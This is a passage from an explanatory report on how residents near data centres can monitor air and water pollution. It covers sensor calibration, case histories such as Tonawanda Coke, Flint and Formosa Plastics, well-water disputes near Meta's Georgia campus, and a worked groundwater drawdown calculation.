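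Heavy smoke needs a different correction formula because the sensors stop responding linearly above about 300 µg/m³, according to Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022) in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*. *Air Sensor Network Analysis Tool* (Barkjohn, Plessel and colleagues, 2025) sets out an extended formula that adds a squared term at high readings and resembles the one behind the EPA's public smoke map.

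For neighbours of a data centre, the main concern with these sensors is unusual pollution sources nearby. The formula describes an average American mixture of particles, and few of the test sites were near major roads, airports or ports. Tennessee and Mississippi also had little test coverage, which is relevant to the dispute over PurpleAir readings in Memphis. Barkjohn and colleagues note that counters of this type correctly measure particles only from about 0.1 or 0.3 micrometres up to 1 micrometre. Fresh exhaust from engines and turbines contains many smaller particles, and the sensors do not detect nitrogen oxides at all. A normal PurpleAir reading beside a gas turbine is therefore weak evidence that the air is clean.

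Unlike smoke, construction dust makes sensors read too low, because large particles scatter little light for their mass. If the true level is 40 µg/m³ and the sensor reads 20, as it might in Phoenix, the correction at 20% humidity lowers the reading to 14.5, which increases the error.

### Twenty thousand tubes in Flanders

Residents can measure nitrogen dioxide without electronics. A diffusion tube absorbs the gas over several weeks, and a laboratory then works out the average concentration. In CurieuzeNeuzen Vlaanderen ("curious noses"), 20,000 people in Flanders, northern Belgium, each put up a tube for a month and posted it back. *Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring* (Yang, 2026), a review of such projects, reports that the organisers calibrated the tubes against reference monitors before and after, with errors of 10 to 20%.

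Everyone used the same kind of tube for the same length of time, so any bias the tubes shared cancels out when one street is compared with another. The map showed higher pollution levels along busy roads than in nearby streets, revealed previously unknown hotspots, and helped researchers improve the regional pollution model.

A monthly average hides short events. If the usual level is 20 µg/m³, a data centre's generators might raise it to 200 µg/m³ during a two-hour test. Spread over the month's 720 hours, the extra 180 µg/m³ would raise the average by 0.5 µg/m³, far less than the tubes' error. Turbines that run every day would be much easier to detect with tubes, provided the group also placed some upwind and on streets with similar traffic.

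Electronic sensors can detect a two-hour event, but cheap nitrogen dioxide sensors also respond to other gases, and their readings drift over time. Yang cites sensors whose readings, after software updates, accounted for about 70 to 80% of the variation recorded by an official station.

### What makes readings usable

Sensors should be collocated, meaning run beside a reference monitor, before they take their first real measurement. In a Kansas campaign described in *Quantifying Prescribed‐Fire Smoke Exposure Using Low‐Cost Sensors and Satellites*, researchers did this with every sensor for 8 to 12 days. The two counters in one sensor agreed with each other less closely than those in the others, but their average agreed with the monitor, so the team kept the sensor. Few residents can put sensors on the roof of an official station without help. In *Something in the Air*, the American Lung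 Association has asked the federal government to fund technical centres that would support collocation and data checks.

One test at the start is not enough, because sensors age. Sylvester and colleagues tested five PurpleAir units that had been outdoors for about a year. After correction, these read 1.2 µg/m³ too low on average, while new ones read 0.7 µg/m³ too high. The evidence is thin, from five sensors over 11 days, and the EPA researchers saw no large decline in units up to two years old. But if the Philadelphia result is typical, a group that took its baseline with new sensors and left them up could miss a real increase of nearly 2 µg/m³. The group could detect this drift by bringing a few units back to the reference monitor every season, or by moving one recently tested sensor around the network.

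For water, duplicates and blanks serve much of the same purpose as side-by-side tests. A duplicate is a second sample taken at the same place and time, and the difference between the two results shows the measurement noise. A blank is purified water that travels with the samples and is handled the same way, so anything the laboratory finds in it is contamination from sources such as the bottles, gloves or car.

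The quality assurance plan should also name the people responsible and set rules for discarding readings. Aceves-Bueno and her colleagues recommend that it state in advance how accurate the data must be for their purpose. A group that decides afterwards which readings look wrong will struggle to convince an operator's lawyer that it did not keep only the most damaging ones. The log should also record ordinary events, such as a neighbour's barbecue or a sensor that someone moved indoors. Owners of public PurpleAir units enter the location themselves, and some positions on the company's map are wrong.

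Raw data should stay public alongside the corrected figures, because corrections change and a group that saved only its corrected numbers could not redo them. The Philadelphia team got slightly better results from a different raw output than the one the EPA researchers built their formula for, and PurpleAir's downloads once had the labels of those two outputs swapped.

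## Surveys and case histories: when community data changed decisions

The randomised trials did not cover prosecutions or court orders. Evidence on these comes from reviews that compare many programmes and from histories of single disputes.

### How quickly 104 schemes led to decisions

Danielsen, Burgess and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental monitoring*, compared 104 schemes that tracked wildlife, habitats or the use of natural resources, described in publications from 1989 to 2009. In 45 of them, scientists did all the work. In 37, local people collected the data and scientists analysed them. In the other 22, local people collected and interpreted the data and presented the findings to decision-makers, which comes close to community-led monitoring.

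One researcher scored each scheme by the level at which people used its findings, from 1 (household) through village, district, region and nation to 6 (international body). They also noted the shortest time from the start of measurement to findings that were ready for a decision. A second person independently scored a random fifth of the schemes and got the same results.

Schemes run entirely by scientists averaged level 4.7, between a region and a nation, and typically took three to nine years. Those run by local people averaged 2.2, just above a village, and typically took a year or less. Schemes where local people only collected the data averaged 4.2, and the time they took was between the other two.

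Much of the difference in speed probably reflects what people were deciding. Across the whole sample, decisions made at higher levels took longer. A village that counts its own fish can close its own fishing ground within weeks, while decisions based on a survey of Antarctic marine life have to go through an international convention. Neighbours of a data centre can seldom act on their findings themselves, because a county board, a state agency or the operator makes the decision. The one-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long they will wait.

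The scores also include decisions that a publication described only as expected, and Danielsen and colleagues did not know whether anyone had carried the decisions out. The sample consists of conservation and resource-use schemes, in which monitors and managers often want the same thing, unlike in campaigns against a polluter.

### Data that nobody used

*A review of citizen science and community-based environmental monitoring* (Conrad and Hilchey, 2010) covered ten years of literature and found that many groups' data were never used in a decision. Sometimes officials doubted how volunteers had collected the readings, and sometimes the group could not get its data to the right person. Most groups in one Nova Scotia survey believed that decision-makers did not use their data, and the same groups admitted that they did not follow consistent procedures. Distrust could also be political. In 1994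 the US Congress called for a new national biological survey to exclude volunteers' data, on the grounds that an "environmentalist agenda" would bias them.

Conrad and Hilchey also looked at twenty programmes from around the world, nine of which had a documented influence on conservation. These nine included six of the eleven programmes that communities led or ran jointly with other parties, and three of the seven led by government or scientists. The difference is far too small to show that community control helps or hurts.

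Later reviews list many more successes. *The societal impact of Open Science* (Cole, Kormann and colleagues, 2024) revisited Conrad and Hilchey's pessimism and concluded that "the tide has turned". It covered 163 papers on the effects of citizen science, meaning research in which members of the public take part. Forty-five of them (28%) showed effects on policy or government, mostly at local or regional level. The most common effect was an agency using volunteers' data to manage a resource or a risk. The review included only papers that reported evidence of an effect, so 28% is not the share of all projects that influence policy or government.

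Other reviews that start from a wider pool of studies find less evidence of effects. *Individual- and community-level impacts of volunteer environmental monitoring* (Stepenuck and Green, 2015) began with 436 journal articles on participatory monitoring and found 35 that reported outcomes for participants, communities or the environment. The evidence on whether volunteers gained a say in decisions was mixed. *Lessons learnt from a systematic review of environmental citizen science* (Storie, Alkhateeb and Suškevičs, 2026) draws on a search of 9,277 articles on environmental citizen science and policy. Its analysis is still preliminary, but it found that studies only rarely reported direct effects on policy. Many researchers never looked for an effect, so the lack of a reported effect does not always mean that the monitoring failed.

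*How does nature conservation citizen science affect policy and decision-making?* (Soria Aguirre and Tormáné Kovács, 2024) reviewed 17 papers and found that projects mostly supplied information early on, and less often shaped a rule or its enforcement. *Engaging communities in addressing air quality* (Ward, Lowther-Payne and colleagues, 2022) found 30 studies of residents working on air pollution, 23 of them in the United States. Some of the projects led organisations to change their policies or practices, but few studies reported whether air quality or health improved.

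An invented example shows how much selection can distort the apparent success rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 monitoring groups change a decision, a success rate of 5%. Researchers write up 40 of the 50 successes, because these make good stories, and only 60 of the other 950 cases. A reviewer who reads all 100 papers will find a success rate of 40%, and one who includes only papers that report an effect will find a rate of 100%.

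Officials' attitudes probably account for some of the unused data. Gumiero and colleagues found volunteers' water tests fairly accurate, but regulators often distrusted the results and made little use of them. *Community Monitoring of Natural Resource Systems and the Environment* (Danielsen, Eicken and colleagues, 2022) lists among the reasons a fear by some scientists and officials that community data will reduce their control over decisions. Better calibration will not remove that fear.

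The case histories that follow have the same selection bias, since four of the five main ones are well known because they had an outcome. They can show how readings came to be used in a decision, but not how often this happens.

### Tonawanda Coke: air samples in a bucket

Tonawanda, a town next to Buffalo, New York, has 53 industrial facilities within a two-mile area, according to AIST's *EPA and DEC Report Progress at Tonawanda Coke*. Residents, several of them seriously ill, suspected air pollution but did not know which plant to blame.

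They used a "bucket", a cheap air sampler that an engineer designed in 1995 for a Californian lawyer whose clients lived near a refinery. A pump or small vacuum cleaner draws outside air into a plastic bag inside a sealed bucket, and a laboratory analyses the air in the bag. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Where regulators failed, citizens took action testing their own air*, laboratories can test a sample for more than 70 gases and 20 sulphur compounds. Conrad and Hilchey report that the EPA evaluated the device and accepted its results as valid.

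According to an organiser's account published by Public Lab, a community science network, the residents built their bucket in 2003 and took a sample one night in August 2004. When the results came back, they did not know what all the numbers meant. The sample contained high levels of benzene, which causes cancer. Other accounts, including a campaign history from Swarthmore College, date the first samples to 2005.

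One bag of air captures only a few minutes at one spot, so the residents could not tell from it which of the 53 facilities had released the benzene. There was also no federal limit on benzene in outdoor air. A hint from a state regulator led the residents to the Tonawanda Coke Corporation, which had baked coal into coke for steelmaking since 1917. They founded the Clean Air Coalition of Western New York and took their data to the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which was slow to commission its own study.

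By 2009 the DEC had been monitoring the area's air intensively for a year in response to the coalition's complaints and had found very high levels of benzene, according to a statement from the New York State Senate. WUSF (2011), a public radio station, reported that the state traced the benzene to the plant about five years after the bucket tests. After the authorities had made the company fix the most obvious leaks, the EPA estimated that 91 tons of benzene a year were still escaping, almost 30 times what the company had reported for 2009. The head of the DEC told WYSO (2011), another public station, that the gas was invisible and that inspectors had lacked the equipment to detect it leaking from pipes.

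Enforcement then moved faster. An agreement with the two agencies cut benzene emissions by at least two-thirds, according to *EPA and DEC Report Progress at Tonawanda Coke Corporation*. In March 2013 a federal jury convicted the company of 11 counts under the Clean Air Act and three under hazardous waste law. In 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge fined the company $12.5 million and ordered it to spend $12.2 million on studies of the pollution's effects on health and the environment. The company's former environmental manager received a year in prison, according to KSL's *US settles with New York coke plant for $12M over pollution*. An appeals court upheld the company's convictions and sentence.

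The plant closed in October 2018. That December, the DEC announced that benzene levels in nearby neighbourhoods had dropped sharply, according to *DEC* (2018), a report by Buffalo's public broadcaster, BTPM. The drop is good evidence that the plant had been raising those levels, because the other sources in the area were still there.

The convictions came nine years after the first bucket sample. The sample led the state to bring better instruments, and the state's findings then led to the involvement of federal investigators, who could enter the plant. The coalition also had to keep pressing during the years when the DEC was reluctant to look.

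### Flint: residents' tap water and a university laboratory

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated lake water from Detroit and began drawing on the Flint River. The city was run by a manager whom the state had appointed to cut costs. The new supply lacked the chemical that keeps pipes from corroding, and lead from old pipes began to dissolve into the water. Residents complained about its colour, smell and taste, but officials told them it was safe.

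In February 2015 the city tested the tap water of one resident, LeeAnne Walters, and found 104 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, against a federal action level of 15. Walters contacted an EPA specialist, and through the EPA reached Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech engineer who studies corrosion in water pipes. Edwards's laboratory found up to 13,200 ppb in samples from her house, more than twice the 5,000 ppb at which the EPA classes waste as hazardous.

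One house could be an exception, so residents and Edwards's team set out to test water from homes across the city. In August 2015 they distributed 300 kits. Each household filled one bottle from a tap that nobody had used for at least six hours, a second after running the water for 45 seconds, and a third after two minutes. The first bottle shows the lead from the household's own plumbing, and the later ones help show whether more is coming from the pipe under the street.

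By early September, 252 kits had come back. A city exceeds the federal action level if more than a tenth of its samples are above 15 ppb, and a tenth of the Flint households were above 25. The households had volunteered, so their water may have been worse than average. The city's own sampling, from January to June 2015, had a larger flaw. It gave an equivalent figure of 11 ppb, but only after state officials had told the city to leave out two high results, one of them the February reading from Walters's house. With both included, the city would have exceeded the action level.

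A state spokesman dismissed the university's findings. The turning point came on 24 September, when Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, released an analysis of children's blood tests. In the published version, the share of young children with high blood lead rose from 2.4% before the switch to 4.9% after it. The share did not change significantly among children outside the city's water system. The hospital's records therefore provided a baseline and a control group, which the residents' test kits lacked.

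State officials disputed these results too, but conceded within about a week. Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October 2015, two months after the first kits went out, although lead levels took much longer to fall. In 2017 the state settled a lawsuit by residents and their allies and agreed to pay at least $87 million, mostly to replace lead pipes.

The Flint case moved much faster than the Tonawanda case because residents measured exactly what the law regulates, using the method it prescribes. Officials could also switch the supply back immediately, in a single step, and the victims were children.

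### Formosa Plastics: pellets as evidence

Formosa Plastics makes raw plastic at Point Comfort, on the Texas coast. Its federal Clean Water Act permit allowed it to release floating solids only in "trace amounts". Diane Wilson, a retired shrimper, began collecting plastic pellets and powder from the water and shores near the plant with former employees and other volunteers. From early 2016 they went out almost every day, bagged what they found, labelled it with the date and place, and took photographs and videos. By the trial in 2019 they had more than 2,400 samples.

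Collecting this evidence did not require a calibrated instrument. Plastic pellets do not occur in nature, drift in from farmland or vary with the weather, and anyone in a courtroom can see them. They were therefore much easier to trace to a source than a falling well level or benzene in the air. A few bags of pellets might have come from one accident, but samples from hundreds of separate days showed that the releases were routine.

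The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter in federal court after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Texas RioGrande Legal Aid brought the suit in July 2017 for Wilson and a local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper. The state regulator eventually fined Formosa about $122,000. In June 2019 the judge called the company a "serial offender" and ruled that it had violated its permit.

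That December the judge approved a settlement in which Formosa agreed to stop releasing plastic, pay $50 million over five years for local environmental projects and pay more for each new release. An independent monitor checks for pellets. The ruling came about three and a half years after daily collection began, and it did not depend on persuading the state regulator.

### Windrush: the companies' own records

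The River Windrush runs through Oxfordshire, in southern England. Residents who had watched the water turn cloudy and lose its fish formed Windrush Against Sewage Pollution in 2018. They needed few instruments of their own, because the sewage companies already measured the flow through their treatment works every 15 minutes. The group obtained these records by requesting them under England's environmental information rules.

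English sewage works may release untreated sewage only in heavy rain and while treating at least the minimum flow set by their permits. Peter Hammond, a member of the group and a retired professor of computational biology, searched the flow records for signs of spills that broke these rules. Flow through a works normally peaks in the morning and evening, when people use more water. When a works diverts part of the sewage into the river before treatment, these peaks are cut off in the record of treated flow.

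Hammond and colleagues, including a scientist from the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, trained software on days when a monitor had recorded a spill, then ran it on older records. They identified 926 probable spills at two works between 2009 and 2020 that had gone unreported, and published the results in *npj Clean Water* in 2021.

Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee took evidence from the group for its inquiry into river pollution. In November 2021 the Environment Agency and Ofwat, the regulator of water companies, opened investigations into sewage works across England and Wales. In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames Water, which serves the Windrush, £104.5 million for failures in its sewage operations.

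It is hard to say how much of this the group caused. The regulators said they acted because companies fitting new monitors had admitted that many works might be breaking their permits. Journalists, anglers and national campaigns were also pressing the regulators. The group's clearest contribution was a method for finding breaches in data that the regulator could have examined itself. The companies could not easily dispute the group's figures, because they came from the companies' own meters.

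### Pennsylvania: years of stream readings and few decisions

From about 2010, gas companies drilled thousands of wells in Pennsylvania's Marcellus Shale. They forced water and chemicals underground to fracture the rock, and some of the water came back up several times saltier than the sea. Volunteers began to monitor small streams that state inspectors rarely visited. The Alliance for Aquatic Resource Monitoring at Dickinson College wrote a monitoring procedure for them and trained about 2,000 people in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states.

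Volunteers regularly measured a stream's depth and conductivity, often weekly. Conductivity rises with dissolved salt. They also sent samples to the college's laboratory to be tested for barium and strontium, metals that are common in the returning water but scarce in most streams. The procedure was sound, the training was good and the college supported the work, but the readings led to few enforcement decisions.

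This was partly because Pennsylvania had no general conductivity limit for small streams, so even a clear rise gave the state nothing to enforce. Road salt and drainage from old coal mines also raise conductivity, which made the source of a rise hard to identify. A weekly visit could easily miss a spill that washed downstream in a few hours, and the state would want its own samples before it acted. Reports of mud washing off a drilling site or pipeline crossing were easier to act on, because builders need erosion permits and an inspector can see the mud.

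The lack of decisions may also mean that most of the streams were not contaminated. Baseline readings are worth having even if contamination never occurs, but a group that judges itself only by the decisions it changes would count them as wasted.

Pennsylvania law gives readings from household wells much more force. Since 2012 it has presumed that a shale gas company is responsible for pollution in any water supply within 2,500 feet of its well if the pollution appears within 12 months. One of the company's main defences is to show, with baseline tests done before drilling, that the pollution was already there, so companies have a strong reason to pay for them.

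*Make America quiet again* describes residents in the Netherlands who measured noise with the country's public health institute, RIVM. Their measurements did not formally enter the decision because the ministry had not commissioned the work. The residents had hoped that the institute would formally present the report to the ministry, perhaps to the minister. Instead, the institute informed the ministry of the report and put it on its website. One participant said that local policymakers had decided to "stick to the calculations".

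### A limit, an ally and a body that must answer

| Case | Legal limit | Main ally | Who acted | First community measurement to main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonawanda | Emission and waste rules, but none for benzene in the air residents sampled | Laboratory, then state and federal investigators | Federal prosecutors and court | About 9 years |
| Flint | Action level for lead in tap water | University, local paediatrician | State and city | 2 months from the kits |
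| Formosa | Permit limit on floating solids | Legal aid lawyers | Federal court | About 3.5 years |
| Windrush | Permit conditions for sewage spills | Research scientists | National regulators | About 7 years, with other pressure |
| Pennsylvania | None for stream conductivity | College | Nobody, in most cases | None |

In every case where community data contributed to an enforceable result, someone had broken a rule, though not always one that covered what residents measured. At Tonawanda, residents sampled benzene in the street, and a jury convicted the company of breaches on its own site. Conrad and Hilchey suggest that groups started by residents may fail because they monitor things that no law covers, and Pennsylvania's stream readings fit that explanation.

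Community data can occasionally help to create a rule. Conrad and Hilchey describe villagers near an industrial estate in India whose air samples formed the basis of a Supreme Court order calling for national standards on toxic gases. The account comes from an organisation that promotes this kind of monitoring, but if it is right, a court can sometimes remedy the lack of a limit.

Some groups needed allies other than laboratories. Formosa's opponents mainly needed lawyers, and the Windrush group needed someone who could write software. In each case the ally supplied the skill residents needed to get their evidence to the official who had to judge it.

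In Bolivia's Katari River basin, Indigenous Aymara residents and university researchers collected 46 water samples over four months (Agramont, Baltodano Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Indigenous community-based approaches to environmental justice through citizen science*). The samples repeatedly exceeded national standards for dissolved solids, phosphate and cloudiness. Agramont and colleagues concluded that participants had learned about the river and their rights, but that this learning could not bring about change without responsive institutions, knowledge of the law and formal ways to hold someone accountable.

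Officials with a duty to respond do not always do so either. Michigan's regulators were responsible for Flint's water and spent months defending it. A court has to rule once it accepts a case, so laws that let citizens sue are especially useful when a regulator is unwilling to act, as in Texas. But evidence faces a harder test in court, because the other side's lawyers can question every sample.

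The five main cases, four of them chosen because they succeeded, cannot prove that the three conditions made the difference. A proper test would include disputes that residents lost despite having a limit, an ally and a responsible agency, but such disputes are seldom written up. The comparison is more useful for helping a group near a data centre choose what to measure. A site that discharges cooling water directly into a river usually needs a Clean Water Act permit, whose limits citizens can enforce in court, as they did against Formosa. Where no rule limits how far pumping may lower the water in a neighbour's well, even excellent readings would leave the group in the same position as Pennsylvania's stream monitors.

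## Wells and streams: measuring water without the operator's help

Most American data centres buy their water from a public system, which usually draws it from a reservoir or well field some distance away. A household well across the road draws on the groundwater beneath it. If the water level in that well drops or the water turns brown, the data centre's use of cooling water is seldom the direct cause, so a neighbour who blames the data centre has to show how else the site could have affected the well.

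Construction can affect wells and streams. Builders who dig below the water table pump groundwater out of the excavation, which engineers call dewatering. Blasting can shake sediment loose, and clearing woodland sends more mud downhill when it rains. After the data centre opens, groundwater may fall because the utility pumps more from its wells to supply it, or because the operator has drilled wells too.

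Between July 2022 and October 2023, the operators of a Michigan gravel pit dewatered it by pumping out as much as 3.85 million gallons a day. Some household wells nearby ran dry or yielded less, and residents reported changes in the quality of their water during the pumping and after it stopped. Ann Arbor Charter Township's *Well water quality impacts from dewatering* (2026) concludes that it is reasonable to attribute the changes in water quality to the fall and recovery of the aquifer's water level.

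Data centre builders can also pump large volumes of groundwater. In St. Joseph County, Indiana, Amazon and General Motors may together take up to 24 million gallons a day from the Kankakee Aquifer under an agreement with county agencies, according to InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025). The companies agreed in 2023 to install monitoring wells. In Linn County, Iowa, contractors on a QTS data centre pumped groundwater without the registration that the state requires above 25,000 gallons a day, The Gazette reported. Registered users must monitor and keep records, so neighbours of unregistered pumping may have no figures to compare with readings from their own wells.

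### Brown water in Newton County, Georgia

Meta broke ground in 2018 on a data centre campus on the line between Newton and Morgan counties, east of Atlanta. Two years earlier, Beverly and Jeff Morris had bought a house with a well about 300 metres from the site. Within months of the groundbreaking, their dishwasher, ice maker, washing machine and toilet stopped working, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025. Jeff Morris traced the failures to sediment in the water. The couple have replaced most of their appliances three times and say they cannot afford a new well, which would cost $25,000.

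Three neighbours reported trouble too. One, three doors down, changes his water filters every month instead of every year. Victor Chafin told WSB-TV (2026) that his well had always turned a little muddy after rain and now did so after the lightest shower, though he could not say that Meta was the cause. But a household across the street from him had no problem. Mud after rain usually means that surface water is getting into a well quickly, through a failed seal or shallow cracks. Clearing a forest uphill could make that water muddier, but an ageing well could also start to leak with no construction nearby.

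Meta commissioned a study of the Morrises' well in 2025 and then said the data centre was "unlikely" to have affected the groundwater supply. It cited the structure of the watershed, the topography and the direction of groundwater flow, according to The Macon Melody's *Can construction cause sediment to settle in drinking water?* By May 2026, a Meta spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that the study "confirmed there is no connection". None of these news reports mentions a second study that would justify the firmer wording.

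The direction of flow is a good argument against groundwater having carried sediment from the site to the houses, but a weaker one against the other explanations. Vibration from blasting travels in every direction and can loosen sediment already in a well. Pumping from an excavation lowers the water level on all sides, including uphill. Meta has said that all the water it used in construction and operation came from a local utility, but contractors could still have pumped out groundwater to keep the excavations dry.

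A baseline study of the wells before construction would have narrowed the dispute, but the Joint Development Authority, the public body that manages the industrial park, did not do one. So there is no record of how high the water stood in the Morrises' well in 2017 or how much sediment it contained. The authority's spokesman said the timing of the trouble could be a coincidence. The date it began is also unclear, because the New York Times article puts it both within months of the 2018 groundbreaking and soon after Meta cleared the oak forest in 2019. Receipts for new appliances can help to date the damage, but they provide little evidence of its cause.

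The dispute became national news on 20 May 2026, when Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez held up two jars of brown water at a congressional hearing and said the data centre was the only difference between that water and clean water. Jars filled in 2026 cannot establish this without samples from before construction or from similar wells farther away. According to the transcript in *Ocasio-Cortez Presses EPA Assistant Administrator Kramer on Jeopardizing Clean Water Access* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), Jessica Kramer, who heads the EPA's water office, promised to look into the matter and said she knew of no rule requiring developers to test wells before building. The EPA later said in an unsigned letter that neither it nor Georgia regulates private wells.

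Around the start of September 2026, the Morrises and three other families sued Meta and the development authority, alleging that tree clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt (*Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Meta called such lawsuits baseless. The court will probably have to weigh competing experts who infer what happened from present conditions.

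The Morrises could still gather some evidence. A camera lowered into the well could show whether the casing has cracked, and a laboratory could compare the minerals in the sediment with soil from the site. They already flush their filter every two days and keep jars of the runoff. With a turbidity meter, which measures how much light the particles in water scatter, they could take a reading at each flush and compare the readings with rainfall and any further blasting.

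The campus's own water use has become part of the argument, although the wells and the county's supply draw on different sources. The head of the water authority told the New York Times that Meta used about 10% of the county's water, while WSB-TV reported 102,000 gallons a day, or 2%. Both figures imply a county total of about 5 million gallons a day, but they differ fivefold on Meta's share. Settling which is right would require the utility's meter readings.

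### What residents have gathered elsewhere

Near other data centres, residents have mostly collected complaints and documents. *Is Data Center Construction Contaminating Your Well Water?* describes a crowd-sourced map with 4,377 concerns about data centres and shows a photograph of tap water from a house opposite a construction site in Louisa, Virginia. Such a map can help a group decide where to put instruments, but a photograph has no scale and no earlier reading to compare it with.

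In Memphis, the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer has tracked how much water Elon Musk's company xAI buys for its Colossus 1 data centre. According to the Memphis Flyer, the group reported purchases of more than 25 million gallons in one month, or 812,502 gallons a day, and expected more in summer. The utility pumps that water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, the city's only source of drinking water. xAI had promised a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling but has put off building it, according to E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*.

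Protect Our Aquifer's figure is a sales total, so it shows how much extra pumping xAI causes but not how far the aquifer has dropped. The utility's wells are spread across the city, so any drop would appear around those wells and not necessarily next to the data centre. A well beside Colossus 1 could therefore stay steady while the site lowers the water level somewhere else.

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, already has some suitable wells for comparison. The county maintains 14 monitoring wells, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) maintains three more in or near the county, according to the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *Groundwater Study FAQs*. Water levels in some wells have changed because of nearby pumping or development, and in one because of an earthquake, but there is no pattern of widespread, irreversible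 decline. The county reports readings from its own wells only twice a year, too seldom to catch a few weeks of dewatering.

The best figures so far for groundwater that operators pump themselves are predictions. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will draw on one of the state's most heavily pumped aquifers. Researchers simulated 17 years of pumping at the maximum permitted rate and found that the water level would drop more than 65 feet beneath parts of the site, Richland Today reported. About 50 wells lie within a mile of the perimeter. Water-level loggers installed in a few of them now could later be used to check the prediction.

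At Pecém, on Brazil's north-eastern coast, a 300 MW data centre under construction will use groundwater in an area where most people depend on wells. The company puts its consumption below 30 cubic metres a day, but a report by federal prosecutors mentions 88. Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*, calculates that even 88 would give a water usage effectiveness of about 0.012 litres per kilowatt-hour, a quarter of the limit in Brazil's new tax scheme for data centres. But this ratio does not measure whether the aquifer can supply that much water. In September 2026 prosecutors and public defenders sued to stop the site from opening until there are pumping tests, a validated model of the aquifer, a full environmental study and consultation with the Indigenous Anacé people.

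No group of neighbours appears to have published a continuous well record from before and after a data centre arrived. Researchers lack such a record too, and Akinade and colleagues found no dataset that links a site's cooling demand with real-time readings of streams and groundwater.

### A network that could settle a dispute

The basic instrument is a level logger, a pressure sensor that hangs on a cable below the water's surface and takes a reading every 15 or 30 minutes. Pressure rises with the depth of water above the sensor. Most cheap loggers' readings also include air pressure, so the group needs one more sensor above ground to measure it and correct for it. Without that correction, a passing storm that lowers air pressure by 20 hectopascals would look like a 20-centimetre fall in the well's water level. Owners can check the loggers with a tape, which gives accurate readings if they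 rest the pump first.

One well can show that the water level dropped but not where the cause is. Pumping lowers groundwater in a "cone of depression", deepest at the pump and shallower with distance, so the group should put loggers in at least three wells at different distances from the site, perhaps 200 metres, 500 metres and 2 kilometres. The wells need to reach the same aquifer. Drillers' reports can help check this because they usually give the depth and the rock. Yordy (2026), in *The Regulatory Blind Spot and Hydrological Reality*, urges well drillers to bring such field data to local planning.

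A control well shows how much of a change in water level is due to weather. Suppose the July level in a well near the site is 1.5 metres lower after construction starts than in the year before, and the level in the control well is 0.4 metres lower. The remaining 1.1 metres needs another explanation. A rain gauge helps to check that both places had similar weather. Pumping records matter as much, because a farmer's new irrigation well could produce the same cone of lowered water levels. Well owners can log their own use, and some large users have to report theirs. In Georgia, industrial sites need a state permit to withdraw more than 100,000 gallons of groundwater a day and must submit reports on their use, according to the Town of Tyrone's *Data Center Groundwater Recharge Memo*.

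The baseline should last at least a year, because groundwater in many places rises in the wet season and falls in the dry one. At a fast-moving project, a year is roughly the time between the rezoning application and the first excavation, so the loggers should go in when the application appears. Water quality needs a baseline too. The Mountain Watershed Association's *Important Notice About Your Water Supply* (2026) gives the same advice to neighbours of a planned gas well in Pennsylvania, where a presumption in state law gives such tests force. Neighbours of a data centre have no similar presumption to help them. The University of Georgia Extension's *How Data Centers Impact Surface and Ground Waters* recommends baseline tests but warns that a later change will not confirm that the data centre caused it, especially in court. The group has to establish that link with the control well, the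 pumping records and the timing.

Warrenville, Illinois, used much of this design before bringing its own Well No. 13 into use. The city and its engineers measured water levels in private wells before, during and after a pumping test, according to the City of Warrenville's *Residential Well Monitoring and New City Well No. 13*. As a condition of approval, a council could ask a data centre developer to do the same and give residents copies of the readings.

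Using household wells keeps the cost down. The University of Memphis has installed eight purpose-built monitoring wells, each about 250 feet deep, at an industrial site in west Tennessee, as part of a programme that has cost more than $700,000, according to the university's *Proactive Groundwater Monitoring at the Megasite*. Purpose-built wells give cleaner records because no household draws water from them.

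### Calculating the drop in a neighbour's well

A group can estimate in advance how large a drop to look for. Hydrologists often use an approximation that H. H. Cooper and C. E. Jacob published in 1946:

**s = (2.3 Q ÷ 4πT) × log₁₀(2.25 T t ÷ r²S)**

Here *s* is the drawdown, the fall in the water level, in metres. *Q* is the pumping rate in cubic metres a day, *t* the time in days and *r* the distance from the pumped well in metres. *T* is transmissivity, which measures how easily water moves through the full thickness of the aquifer. *S* is storativity, the volume of water that the aquifer releases under each square metre when the level drops by one metre.

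Suppose a site pumps 1,000 cubic metres a day, about 264,000 US gallons, for a year. The transmissivity is 500 square metres a day and the storativity 0.0002, which means that a one-metre drop releases only 0.2 litres per square metre. That is typical of a confined aquifer, where a layer of clay or rock keeps the water under pressure. For a household well 1 kilometre away:

- 2.3 × 1,000 ÷ (4π × 500) = 0.366
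- 2.25 × 500 × 365 ÷ (1,000² × 0.0002) = 2,053, whose logarithm is 3.31
- 0.366 × 3.31 = 1.2 metres

The effect of a 1.2-metre drop in water level depends on the well. An owner with 20 metres of water above the pump would not notice it, while one with a shallow well might lose their supply in a dry summer.

The aquifer's properties are the weak point, since few neighbours know them. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

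| Change to the example | Drawdown after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 m |
| Transmissivity 100 m² a day | 4.8 m |
| Transmissivity 1,000 m² a day | 0.7 m |
| Storativity 0.002 | 0.8 m |
| Storativity 0.1, an aquifer with no confining layer | about 0.25 m |
| Distance 300 m | 1.6 m |
| Distance 5 km | 0.7 m |

The approximation fails for the unconfined aquifer, so that row uses the fuller equation that Cooper and Jacob simplified. The same pumping could cause a drop of anywhere from 25 centimetres to nearly 5 metres, depending on which plausible aquifer is assumed. An operator's consultant and a residents' expert could each defend a different figure by choosing a different transmissivity.

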